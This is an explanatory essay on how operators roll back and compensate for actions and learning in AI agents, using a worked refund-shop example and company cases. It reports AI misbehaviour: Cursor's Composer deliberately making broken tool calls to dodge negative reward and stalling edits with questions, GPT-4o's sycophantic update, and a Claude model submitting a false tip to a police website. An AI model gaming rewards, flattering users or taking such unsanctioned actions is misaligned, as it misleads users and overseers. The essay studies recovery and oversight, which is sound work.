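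Undoing changes inside the system worked well. In 15 trials with staged failures, Cordon discarded the agent's file changes in a median of about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could continue every time. Restoring the files with Git, a common tool for tracking code versions, left a median of 73 differences, and the agent could never continue. A more thorough Git clean-up worked in 12 of the 15 trials.

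### What waiting costs

Some tasks can't continue until an action has produced a result. For example, a travel agent may need a flight's confirmed arrival time to choose a hotel, but can't get it while the booking is still in a queue. The system then has to commit the flight booking and may have to cancel it later, which turns the task into a saga. If the airline offers temporary holds, the agent can hold a seat while looking for a hotel.

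The support agent rarely needs the bank's answer, but it needs to know that the refund is still waiting. If the tool returns "paid" when it has only queued the request, the agent will tell the customer that the money is on its way, and the shop may still cancel the refund. The tool should return "queued", so that the agent can tell the customer that it has requested the refund.

Waiting for approval also takes time. In Cordon's tests, tasks averaged 25.6 seconds without the system and 31.4 seconds when it asked for approval and always received it. The wait would probably be much longer in a shop where a manager has to read each request. Holding actions back did not seem to stop agents from finishing ordinary tasks, since they did about as well with Cordon as without it on two benchmarks of such tasks.

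Since the wrongful refunds came from transactions that succeeded, the shop could also hold payments in the queue for a while after commit. If it paid refunds every evening and discovered the fault in the afternoon, it could delete that day's wrongful refunds before paying them. It could hold refunds longer when the decision relied on a recently learned rule, since there has been less time to find faults in the rule. This is a proposal, and it would make honest customers wait for their money.

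### Three classes of tool action

Once an action has left the queue, the shop's options depend on what kind of action it was.

| Class | Example | How the shop undoes it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly reversible | The agent changes the delivery note on an order that nobody has processed | It restores the old note | Only the entries in the log |
| Compensable with a remainder | The agent books a courier | It cancels the booking | A cancellation fee |
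| Irreversible | The agent emails one customer another customer's address | It can't | Someone knows the address |

An action can move from one class to another over time. A refund is exactly reversible while it is in the shop's queue. After sending it to the bank, the shop can often still cancel it, but the customer may already have seen a notice of the payment. Once the payment settles, the shop has to ask for the money back, and if the customer refuses, it has to write off the loss. In *A Conversation with Jim Gray*, an interview in Dr. Dobb's, Gray described the same situation with a dollar bill. After handing it over, he could only ask for its return, which is a new action.

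Other people's decisions can also change an action's class. The shop can correct a wrong price on its website only until a customer orders at that price. The log should record any cancellation deadline, and the system should check an action's current status before trying to undo it, instead of relying on fixed labels like MemTX's.

### Finding the right compensation

Two agent systems focus on actions that have already reached the outside world. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) has language models plan a task and give each step a compensating action. Its main example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne with five bookings: a flight, a Berlin hotel, a train, a Cologne hotel and a return flight. If the Cologne hotel is full, SagaLLM cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the first flight. It also records which bookings depend on which, so it can replan only the part of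 the trip that the failure affects.

To cancel a hotel booking, an agent needs the booking reference and the hotel's terms, but a language model may lose track of both in a long conversation. SagaLLM therefore saves confirmation numbers, prices, cancellation policies and deadlines outside the model.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* criticises SagaLLM for letting a language model choose the compensations, write the code that runs the plan, and work out what information to give each compensation. With the wrong information, a compensation could cancel the wrong booking. SagaLLM also can't recover agents whose steps a programmer has written as ordinary code.

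In RAC, a fixed program handles most of the recovery and logs every tool call and its result. If a call fails, the program retries it unless the fault looks permanent. If the call still fails, the program prompts a language model for another tool that could do the job. If that fails too, the program uses the log to determine which steps relied on which, then compensates for every completed step, starting with those that relied on others.

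RAC lets a developer specify in advance that "cancel flight" undoes "book flight", either in the agent's settings or in the tool's description. RAC uses a language model to find a compensation only when nobody has supplied one. The shop should supply every compensation in advance, as with the model's weights.

If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. Stopping with an error instead would block many harmless operations, such as a print command. But RAC would make the same assumption about the shop's email tool, so it would skip an email containing a false promise to a customer as if it were harmless. The shop could prevent this by requiring every tool to have a compensation or be explicitly labeled as either not needing one or impossible to compensate.

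Undoing steps in reverse order can also be expensive. Suppose the Berlin hotel's free cancellation ends in five minutes and the train company takes ten minutes to confirm a refund. A system that waits for the refund before cancelling the hotel will have to pay for the room. If two compensations do not depend on each other, the one with the nearer deadline should go first. SagaLLM saves the deadlines, but neither system is described as using them to set the order.

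### How SagaLLM and RAC performed

Chang and Geng tested four language models on scheduling problems. In one, Pat is driving two friends from Boston airport to a wedding when, at 1:00, an accident triples travel times around the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had Pat set off for the airport at 1:05, although in the original plan he had already arrived there at 12:40. An agent that similarly lost track of which payments it had made could cancel a refund it never sent, or overlook one it had sent.

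SagaLLM keeps completed actions in a log that later plans cannot change, and recalculates only what remains. For example, if Pat has driven for 10 minutes of a 40-minute journey when the remaining 30 minutes become 90, the whole journey takes 100 minutes. Chang and Geng explain how their system would handle these cases but give no success rates. The problems involve no payments, so a compensation in them means changing a timetable.

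RAC's developers compared it with SagaLLM using Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a set of customer-service tasks, an agent could also succeed by handing the customer to a person. On telecom problems, SagaLLM succeeded in every run, but it completed only 2% of the tasks itself and handed off the rest, while RAC completed 99% itself. The developers then wrote three harder problems with failures that the instructions did not mention, and ran each three times. They repeated these tests with GPT-5.4, a stronger model.

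| Problem | SagaLLM, Gemini | RAC, Gemini | SagaLLM, GPT-5.4 | RAC, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down temporarily | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| A machine breaks down for good | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings fails, so the agent must cancel the other two | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The flight problem is closest to what the shop needs because the agent has to undo actions that have already succeeded. Neither system solved it with the stronger model. Three runs are too few to say much about small differences, but enough to show that neither system can do this reliably yet.

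Unnecessary compensations could also cost money, since real hotels and airlines could charge a fee for each cancellation. On a problem about getting a family home for Thanksgiving dinner, SagaLLM ran 137 compensations and RAC ran none. RAC's developers think SagaLLM ran so many because it makes a new plan after each surprise and cancels parts of the old one. RAC also ran unnecessary compensations on the flight problem, where it ran 15 although the task needed only two.

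The comparison may be unfair to SagaLLM, because its published code did not run properly and RAC's developers repaired it themselves after SagaLLM's creators did not reply. RAC's figures are also somewhat inconsistent. One table lists three successes out of three on the Thanksgiving problem, and another lists one. The paper reports an advantage of 1.5 to 8 times in speed and computing, while the conference abstract for *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* reports 10 times or more.

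Most of the tests also let a language model find RAC's compensations, so they provide little evidence about the safer option of choosing them by hand. The developers tested hand-chosen compensations on seven of the planning problems, not including the flight problem, and RAC succeeded in all 21 runs.

### When the compensation fails

Compensation can fail, for example when a hotel refuses a cancellation or a bank can't recover a payment. Gray's last resort in such cases was to send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

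SagaLLM checks whether its compensations have restored a consistent state, but Chang and Geng do not describe what it should do if they have not. When a compensation fails, RAC logs the failure and reports it to the user. In RAC's published pseudocode, the error also ends the rollback. If RAC could not cancel the hotel, it would never try to cancel the flight, and the user would have to notice that the flight was still booked.

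Once an action has left its outbox, Cordon passes it on for audit or compensation instead of trying to undo it, with a record of where it went, what it contained and who authorised it. Chen and colleagues did not test what happens after this handoff. If a crash interrupts a command and Cordon can't determine how much of it ran, it flags the command for manual review.

The shop can improve on this by treating each compensation as another action in the outside world. The request to recover refund 841-1 should go through the same queue and have its own number, so the shop can repeat it safely. If it keeps failing, the system should continue with the compensations that don't depend on it and give the failed one to a named person. That person will need the amount, the deadline and a list of what the system has already tried.

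### What compensation leaves behind

Bruce Lindsay, who worked with Gray at IBM, gave an extreme example of a compensation in *Jim Gray at IBM* (2008). If the missile has been fired, he wrote, the compensation could be to "debit quantity on hand and send apologies". The debit will always correct the stock records, but the apologies do nothing for anyone the missile hit.

The shop's equivalent is an email that wrongly promises a refund on an opened kettle. The shop can send a correction an hour later, but by then the customer may have bought another kettle, expecting the refund, and the correction does not undo that purchase. Customers who have received one false promise may also doubt the next genuine one, and the shop's accounts will not record that doubt.

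Sometimes the compensation does more harm than the mistake. Demanding ten dollars back from a loyal customer could easily cost the shop more than ten dollars in lost orders. The shop might reasonably let customers keep small refunds and ask for only large ones back, or honour the promise for anyone who had already relied on it. These are business decisions, so a manager should make them in advance rather than leave them to the agent.

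In a more serious case on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Post-deployment learning did not cause the false tip, but an operator faces the same problem once a message has gone out, whatever the reason.

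Restoring or replacing the model would have left the tip in the police's records. The police later found that the tip had been marked as spam and had never reached them, so the harm was small, though not because of anything Anthropic did. CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. If the tip had reached a detective, the warning would probably have come too late to prevent wasted work.

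Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action. The company judged that the cases it had found had minimal effects, and it notified each government agency involved. Holding every outgoing form in a review queue would have given someone a chance to stop these submissions.

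### When the mistake changes the next training data

Wrongful refunds also change how customers behave, and the shop trains its models on conversations with those customers. People who got their money back on an opened kettle will ask again and tell their friends. If the shop restores the old weights, customers will still expect refunds that the old model has to refuse.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied models that influence their own data in *Performative Prediction*. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the data that appear while a model with weights θ is in use. Each retraining then chooses

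θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it brings about gives the same model again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model:

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data shift when the model changes, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the loss's gradient can change.

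Suppose the shop's model is a single number θ, the number of requests to return opened goods that it predicts per 100 orders. A model with a higher θ treats these requests as more normal, and customers respond by making 4 + θ/2 of them per 100 orders. Retraining sets θ to the number of requests the shop actually received. Starting from 4, θ moves to 6, then 7, then 7.5, and approaches 8, where retraining no longer changes it because 4 + 8/2 = 8. With half the squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 1 and ε is one half, so the condition holds. If each extra predicted request led to more than one extra actual request, θ would keep growing.

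Now suppose the false refund rule raises the number of requests from 8 to 12 per 100 orders, and the shop restores the model with θ = 8. In this framework, the data depend only on the model in use, so requests would return to 8 immediately. But real customers remember the false rule. If half of the excess remains each month, the shop will receive 10 requests per 100 orders in the first month after the restoration, 9 in the second and 8.5 in the third. The weights are the same as before the fault, but a model retrained on the first month's data would learn θ = 10.

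Training on customer satisfaction could do more damage. A customer who got a refund in May and a refusal in July will probably give the July conversation a bad rating, even if the agent followed the policy. Reinforcement learning on those ratings would push the restored model back towards wrongful refunds. An automatic rollback triggered by complaints might replace the restored model with the faulty one.

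The shop can limit this by marking the affected records before it trains again.

| Record | How to use it |
|---|---|
| The agent followed the false rule | Leave it out of training, or replace the agent's answer with the correct one |
| A customer mentions an earlier wrongful refund | Keep it, but judge the answer against the policy and ignore the rating |
| The shop corrects a promise or asks for money back | Keep it apart from ordinary refund conversations, so that the agent doesn't learn to reclaim valid refunds |
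| An unrelated conversation from the same weeks | Keep it as usual |

Deleting every conversation from the affected weeks would be simpler, but the shop would lose whatever else the agent could learn from them, such as how to help customers during a courier strike. Marking the records also lets the shop later change which ones it uses.

Some of the influence will go unmarked, because a customer who heard from a friend that the shop takes back opened kettles may never mention it. The shop should therefore also track how often customers ask to return opened goods, and wait until the rate is close to its old level before treating new requests as ordinary training data.

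## A recovery worked through with numbers

In this invented example, the shop's agent makes 2,000 refund decisions a day. The lookup tool returns another outdated policy, under which the shop gives no refunds on goods bought with a gift voucher. On day 0 the agent saves this as a rule in its memory. On day 3 the shop trains an adapter on recent lessons, including the rule, and on day 10 it merges the adapter into the base weights. On day 14 someone checking old decisions notices the mistake.

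The rule makes the agent wrongly refuse 1% of requests, or 20 a day, and the shop owes each of these customers $40. After 14 days, it owes 280 customers a total of $11,200. If the shop had found the rule on day 3, before training the adapter, it would have wronged 60 customers. If it had found the rule on day 10, before the merge, it would have wronged 200. These figures assume that the error rate stays at 1%. It could rise after consolidation, because the agent no longer has to find the rule in memory to follow it.

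### The order of recovery

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an email server with a three-stage undo function: rewind, repair and replay. An operator who misconfigured a spam filter can return the server to an earlier state, correct the filter and have the server process the lost mail again. The shop's recovery needs the same three stages, with some work before and after them.

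1. Stop learning and promotion. The agent can go on answering customers, but it saves no new memories and the shop starts no training runs or releases. Otherwise the list of things to repair keeps growing.
2. Hold irreversible tools. Payments and refusal emails wait in a queue, and a person checks every refusal. If the agent refuses 200 requests a day and each check takes three minutes, this is ten hours' work a day. Learning has to stop first, or the agent could draw its own lesson from the blocked calls, such as that refunds no longer work.
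3. Save the present state as evidence. The shop copies the memory, adapter, weights and logs before the repair overwrites them. It will need the faulty model later to check that its tests can detect the fault.
4. Find the first bad commit. Starting from a wrongful refusal, the shop follows the provenance records back to day 0. If it stopped at the merge, it would restore the old weights and then load the day 3 adapter, which also contains the rule.
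5. Trace the dependants. This search runs forward from the first bad commit, so it can't start before the shop has found that commit.
6. Choose a restore point. X uses the latest checkpoint saved before the first affected training step. Here that is the copy of the base weights from just before the merge, provided that the search found no earlier contamination in them.
7. Restore. The shop loads that copy, withdraws the rule and its dependants from memory, and retrains the adapter without the rule before merging it again.
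8. Replay the sound updates that followed the merge, leaving the wrongful refusals out of their training data. Each update has to start from the repaired weights.
9. Compensate the customers. The repaired agent can help to identify them, which is why this step follows the replay.
10. Test the complete model. The customers' money doesn't have to wait for this, because the shop owes it whether or not the model passes.
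11. Reopen in stages. The shop sends the model a little traffic, then releases the tools, and turns learning back on last. If part of the rule has survived, it can't spread in the meantime.

### If learning stays on during the repair

Suppose 60 notes, summaries and procedures depend on the rule, and the staff can check ten an hour. With learning off, they finish in six hours. If agents keep writing four new dependent items an hour, the backlog shrinks by only six an hour and the work takes ten hours. If agents write ten an hour, the staff never finish.

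Databases under attack have the same problem. *Design and Evaluation of A Data Partitioning-Based Intrusion Management Architecture for Database Systems* (2018) describes a recovery system that briefly stops all concurrent transactions while it identifies the ones the attack has affected. Transactions that kept running could read damaged data and spread the damage further.

Scheduled training can also undo the repair. Say the shop finds the rule on day 14, leaves learning on and finishes its repair on day 18. In those four days the faulty model wrongly refuses another 80 customers, and each night the shop trains a new adapter on the day's conversations. None of these adapters is on the list of dependants the shop drew up on day 14. Once the shop loads one of them onto the clean weights, the agent may start refusing voucher refunds again.

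### Paying each customer once

The shop can find only some of the 280 customers from the log of memory searches. After day 3 the agent could refuse a voucher refund without retrieving the rule, so later cases may be missing from the log. The shop can instead rerun the repaired agent on all 2,800 requests refused during the 14 days, with the payment tool disconnected, and have a person check those where the decision changes.

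Brown and Patterson's server uses a similar comparison. It records users' requests rather than the results, because replaying the old results would bring back the errors. During replay, it compares what users see now with what they saw before. It acts only on differences that matter to them, often by putting an explanation in the user's mailbox.

When replaying a failed email, the server does not deliver it if the sender has already received the final failure notice, because the sender may have acted on that notice. A customer who received a refusal may likewise have sold the goods cheaply, thrown them away or recovered the money through a card company. The shop should therefore check for an earlier payment, explain the mistake and offer the $40, rather than simply complete the old request. It should make this offer even if the customer can no longer return the goods.

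Brown and Patterson's server typically waits four hours before sending the final notice, to give an operator time to correct a fault. Delaying refusals by four hours would help if the shop found the error the same afternoon, but not if finding it took 14 days.

If the program that sends the compensation crashes after 150 payments and restarts from the beginning, it pays those customers twice, for a total of $6,000 too much. Running the whole batch of 280 twice would cost an extra $11,200. The request numbers described earlier prevent this, but only if every payment uses them. A manager who settles a complaint by hand has to use the same number the batch uses for that customer's payment, or the customer will receive $80 instead of $40.

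### Three ways to repair the weights

Suppose the shop has made 30 good updates since the merge. Training and testing each one takes two hours, and testing the complete model takes a day. The shop could restore the old weights and replay the updates, unlearn the rule in the current model, or block the behaviour for now and retrain later.

| Repair | Time | The 30 later updates | The rule |
|---|---|---|---|
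| Restore and replay | About three and a half days | Repeated, and some may fail their tests | Gone from the weights, if the training data is clean |
| Unlearn in place | About a day | Kept, with possible damage | Weakened, and may return |
| Block and retrain later | About an hour | Kept | Still in the weights |

Replay takes about as long as the original training. X replayed the run on a model of 2.8 billion weights in 3,136 seconds, and the original took 3,183. *Ancora* (2025) applies the same approach to web applications after an attack. It identifies the database operations that came from the malicious request, rewinds the database and replays the legitimate transactions.

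Some sound updates may fail the release gate the second time. At the 22.5% refusal rate that Qin and colleagues measured on simulated robots, the shop would lose about seven of the 30, but the rate varied so much between runs that the shop could lose anywhere from zero to 15. For written skills, Yi and colleagues found that at most 15% of proposals were eventually rejected in each of six settings, which would be at most four or five of the 30.

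An update may also be refused by chance. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), two runs of an unchanged memory package on 10 to 14 tasks could differ by about 12 percentage points. For all 18 candidates that that paper's gate refused, the measured change was small enough to be consistent with no real change. The shop should therefore keep the seven updates and test them again with more trials. *EVISKILL* (2026) followed 96 edits that its system had saved from rejected skill revisions, and 72.9% of them later entered accepted versions. At that rate, the shop would recover about five of its seven updates. However, each of those edits had already passed a smaller test, and they changed written skills, which are easier to combine than weights.

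Unlearning in place avoids the replay, but later training can bring the rule back, as happened with the BBC articles described earlier. In *DurableUn* (2026), gradient ascent lowered a model's accuracy on the unwanted data to 2.8%, but 50 steps of training on unrelated public data brought it back up to 43.6%. Accuracy also rose with two other methods, though by less, and fell from 4% to zero with the paper's own method. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) notes that harmless training should not bring the content back in a model retrained without it, because that model never learned it. The shop can therefore test the repair by training a copy of the repaired model on harmless data and asking the copy about vouchers.

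The test also has to use the version of the model that customers will talk to. Operators often compress a model to four bits per weight to save memory, and *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that compression restored some of the forgotten knowledge after every gradient-based method it examined.

Training the current model on examples of correct voucher refunds, instead of rolling it back, could make the shop's agent start paying refunds that nobody is owed. *Pioneer Agent* (2026), a system that improves small language models in production, added 17 training examples to fix two remaining errors on one benchmark, but accuracy fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, and it rolled back to the earlier version. Its successive corrections to a spam filter made the filter alternate between catching too little and catching too much.

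Blocking is the fastest repair. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (2025) describes a system whose operators can release simple signatures quickly while slower tests of other components continue. The operators never alter a version after deploying it, so they can easily go back to it. For the shop, a signature could be a fixed rule that sends every refusal on a voucher purchase to a person. If the order record omits the voucher in one case in 20, the rule still misses one wrongful refusal a day, which adds up to 30 customers and $1,200 over a month.

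A learned filter would need its threshold rechecked whenever the model changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studied filters that read a model's internal activity and kept the same threshold when the model changed. With a target of 1% false alarms, the threshold failed in 8 of 9 main comparisons in one phase and 3 of 9 in another, mostly by blocking too much. The remedy is to run stored harmless requests through each new model and reset the threshold if the false-alarm rate has moved. A fixed rule that reads the order record doesn't need this check because it doesn't depend on the model.

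In this case, the shop should block the refusals within the hour and then restore and replay. It has a clean copy only four days old, and 30 updates are few enough to repeat. Other facts would lead to a different choice:

- Without a clean copy, the shop would have to unlearn the rule or retrain from a much older model.
- With 360 later updates, replay would take a month, during which the agent would learn nothing new. Subtracting a task vector made from the clean copy would then be worth trying first.
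- If the shop already planned to replace the model next week, it could block the refusals until then.
- If the bad update contained a customer's private details, blocking would not be enough, because the details would remain in the weights.
- If the agent expressed the error in many different ways, no simple filter would catch it, and people would have to check every refusal until the repair was complete.

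### Closing the accounts

Suppose the shop can't reach 28 of the 280 customers, because they have changed their email address or never reply.

| Result | Entries |
|---|---|
| Restored | Memory without the rule; clean weights; a retrained adapter; about 23 of the 30 later updates, with seven waiting for another test |
| Compensated | 252 customers, who receive $10,080 |
| Lost | $1,120 for the 28 customers the shop can't reach; the time everyone waited; any trust or custom that the refusals cost |

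The shop would have paid the $10,080 anyway if the agent had followed the policy, so it is not a loss. The shop still owes the remaining $1,120 and should record it as a debt rather than a gain, so that it can still pay a customer who writes a year later.

In this example, one in ten wrongly refused customers never receives the refund, so a wrongful refusal is less safe than it seemed earlier, even though the shop still has the money and could pay it later. A new rule that withholds refunds can still take effect sooner than one that grants them, but the shop should start checking its refusals on the first day.

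### How long to wait and how long to keep copies

The number of customers harmed is

N = r · e · T

where r is the number of decisions a day, e is the share the agent gets wrong because of the rule, and T is the number of days until the shop detects the error and stops it. In this case, 2,000 × 0.01 × 14 = 280. Total waiting time grows faster, with the square of T, because the shop wrongs more customers and the earliest ones wait longer. By day 14 the customers had waited seven days on average, or 1,960 days between them. If the shop had found the error on day 7, it would have wronged half as many customers, and their total wait would have been a quarter as long.

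The formula doesn't include where the rule is stored. Delaying the merge would not have spared any customers, because the agent was already following the rule from memory. A delay does make the repair easier, since deleting a memory record takes far less work than replaying 30 updates. The shop should therefore wait before each consolidation step until it would probably have noticed a serious error.

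It can estimate that time if someone checks n randomly chosen decisions a day against the written policy. The chance of missing the error for T days is (1 − e)ⁿᵀ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong decision, T has to be about

T ≈ 3 / (n · e)

| Daily check | Days for a 95% chance of detection | Customers harmed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 20 decisions of any kind | 15 | 300 |
| 100 decisions of any kind | 3 | 60 |
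| 10 refusals | 3 | 60 |

The shop needs far fewer checks here if it looks only at refusals, because one refusal in ten is wrong, compared with one decision in a hundred overall. But the shop would then never find a rule that grants too many refunds, such as the one about opened goods, so it should also check some payments.

With 20 checks a day, there is still a 13% chance that nobody has noticed the error by day 10, so the shop merged too early and should have waited about 15 days. With ten refusals a day as well, it could have trained the adapter soon after day 3 with little risk of this kind of error. An adapter also needs a shorter wait than a merge because the shop can unload it.

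Rarer errors take longer to find. At an error rate of 0.1%, 20 checks a day need about 150 days to find the error, but the agent wrongs only two customers a day, so the total is again 300. The error rate cancels out when the two formulas are combined, giving N ≈ 3r/n, so only more checks, or better-chosen ones, reduce the number of customers wronged. No shop would hold back every lesson for 150 days, so it has to accept that some rare errors will reach the weights and keep a way to remove them.

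The shop should keep a copy of the old weights for the detection time plus the repair time. This period has to start at the merge, because the merge can introduce a new error. If a repair takes four days, the shop must keep the copy for 19 days to cover errors that affect 1% of decisions, and for 154 days to cover those that affect 0.1%. If it had kept only its last three nightly copies, it would have had no clean weights on day 14, because all three would date from after the merge.

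Keeping a copy from every night for 154 days would take up about 21.6 terabytes for a model with 70 billion weights. The shop could instead keep only nine copies, roughly 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 256 days old, which would take up 1.26 terabytes. If an error entered 70 days ago, the shop would have to start from the 128-day-old copy and replay more updates than it would with nightly copies, but it would never have to replay much more than twice as many days as necessary.

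Taking copies more than once a day would do little to reduce the replay. If the shop trains on its decisions in order and 20 wrong ones are scattered among a day's 2,000, the first comes after about 95 decisions on average, by X's formula. Even with a copy from just before that one, the shop would have to replay about 95% of the day's decisions.

Replay also needs the training log and the data. The log is small. For X's run on the model with 2.8 billion weights, it took up 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint. The data may be harder to keep. If the shop has to delete its conversations after 90 days, it can't replay anything older, however many copies of the weights it has.

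## Checking a claim of reversibility, and what companies do now

The shop could recover because it had kept a clean copy of its weights and the records needed for a replay. An outside auditor of a real product usually can't see whether the company has kept either, so the auditor has to start from what the company has published. Companies have published a good deal about how their products learn from use, but much less about how they would undo that learning.

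### Training on live use

The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion to accept or ignore. In 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described how the company trains the model on those choices. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

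0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains from showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

This training needs fresh data at every step. It estimates how to raise the average reward J with the formula

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) · ∇ log π_θ(a | s)]

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the suggestion, R is the reward, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability that a model with weights θ makes that suggestion. The average E must be taken over suggestions made by the model with exactly those weights. After a step changes the weights, the old data no longer comes from the current model, so Cursor releases the new version and collects more. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours, which at more than 400 million requests a day is roughly 25 to 33 million requests.

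Cursor now trains its coding agent, Composer, in a similar way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in a March 2026 post, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, that they can release a new version as often as every five hours. They turn users' responses into rewards, adjust all the weights, run a set of tests and deploy the new version if the tests show no significant regression.

Neither post mentions returning to an earlier version or removing one user's influence. Cursor can probably return to an earlier version, since it already switches versions several times a day and switching back needs only a saved copy. The company has not disclosed how long it keeps old versions.

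Removing one bad round and keeping the later ones would be much harder. If Cursor found a fault after a week, about 33 later versions could have been built on the faulty one. A replay from before the fault would produce different weights, but the saved data would still come from the versions that users actually had. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on another version's data is more difficult and more likely to push a behaviour too far. The replay method used for the shop is therefore less justified here, even if Cursor has logged everything.

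Cursor describes two faults that led it to change later training. It originally discarded examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by making broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor began counting those calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it got no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Both repairs resemble compensating actions, because they push later versions away from a habit without erasing the training that produced it.

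The broken tool calls are also a warning about cleaning training data. If the shop dropped every conversation that ended badly, its agent could learn to end difficult conversations in ways that get them dropped. Where possible, the shop should correct the wrong answer and keep the example.

### The GPT-4o reversal

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch. Each combined many smaller changes that staff had tested separately. The April 2025 update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

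| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | It completes the release and begins two days of monitoring |
| Sunday 27 April | It concludes that the model is not behaving as expected, and changes the standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | It starts a full return to the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

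The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first and paying users followed on 29 April. Changing the instructions first was sensible because it reduced the harm quickly and gave the company time to switch versions without causing new faults.

The update's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). It gave more weight to the positive results and released the model.

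The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. The trial with users also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people rate flattery highly, a model that training has made more flattering will pass such a trial.

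OpenAI has disclosed only part of what happened to the effects of the update.

| What the update affected | After the reversal | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The model that answers users | The previous version is back in use | OpenAI's account |
| Useful changes in the same update | Users lose them too | Inference from the full return to the old version |
| Memories that ChatGPT saved during those days | They probably stay as they were | Inference; OpenAI mentions no repair |
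| Ratings that users gave to flattering answers | They could enter later training | Inference; OpenAI does not say whether it excluded them |
| Advice that users had already followed | OpenAI cannot take it back | Inference from the nature of the action |

The memories matter because OpenAI found that user memory made the flattery worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. A note saved after a flattering conversation could therefore influence the restored model. The model's advice may have mattered more. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of the model supporting delusions and destructive ideas. Like the shop's customer who had bought a second kettle, anyone who acted on such an answer over the weekend had done something that restoring the model could not undo.

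OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. These changes should make another reversal less likely, but they don't expand what a reversal can undo.

A limited search found no company account of a comparable reversal in 2026. Such reversals may still have happened, since a company that releases several versions a day could withdraw a bad one without most users noticing.

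### What a rollback button covers

Some platforms for building agents offer rollback as a standard feature. DigitalOcean's *How to Rollback to a Previous Version of Agents*, last edited in April 2026, describes a button that compares two versions of an agent's settings and then restores the older one. The comparison includes the agent's instructions, search rules and knowledge bases (collections of documents the agent can search).

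The button works only if everything the old version used is still available. If someone has deleted one of its knowledge bases, the operator can't go back to that version. This suggests that a saved version points to a knowledge base rather than containing a copy, although DigitalOcean does not state this directly. If so, a false refund rule added to a knowledge base could still be there after a rollback. An operator should test this before relying on the button, by adding a harmless sentence to a document in the knowledge base, rolling back and searching for the sentence.

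DigitalOcean's instructions do not cover actions the agent has already taken or memories from its conversations. The company offers no automatic rollback for agents deployed with its Agent Development Kit, so developers have to redeploy the old code. The restored agent also gets a new hash, a short code that identifies a version. An auditor therefore can't confirm the rollback by matching hashes and has to compare the agent's settings and answers instead.

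In the terms used for the shop, the button can reverse an edit to a prompt and possibly an edit to a skill. An operator who needs to undo more than that has to build a separate way to do so.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act's rules for systems that keep learning apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that identify people biometrically or serve as safety components in regulated products. A shop's refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but an agent that decided claims for public benefits probably would.

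Article 15, as published by the European Commission, requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence a learning system's future inputs. They must also address any such feedback loops that remain. In the shop, a loop would form if customers kept asking for refunds because the agent once granted them. Under the article, a system may achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans, but the developer does not have to be able to remove a particular lesson.

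Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after release. The article does not mention records that link a conversation to a memory, an adapter and a merged model, so a company could probably comply with it and still be unable to trace a false rule.

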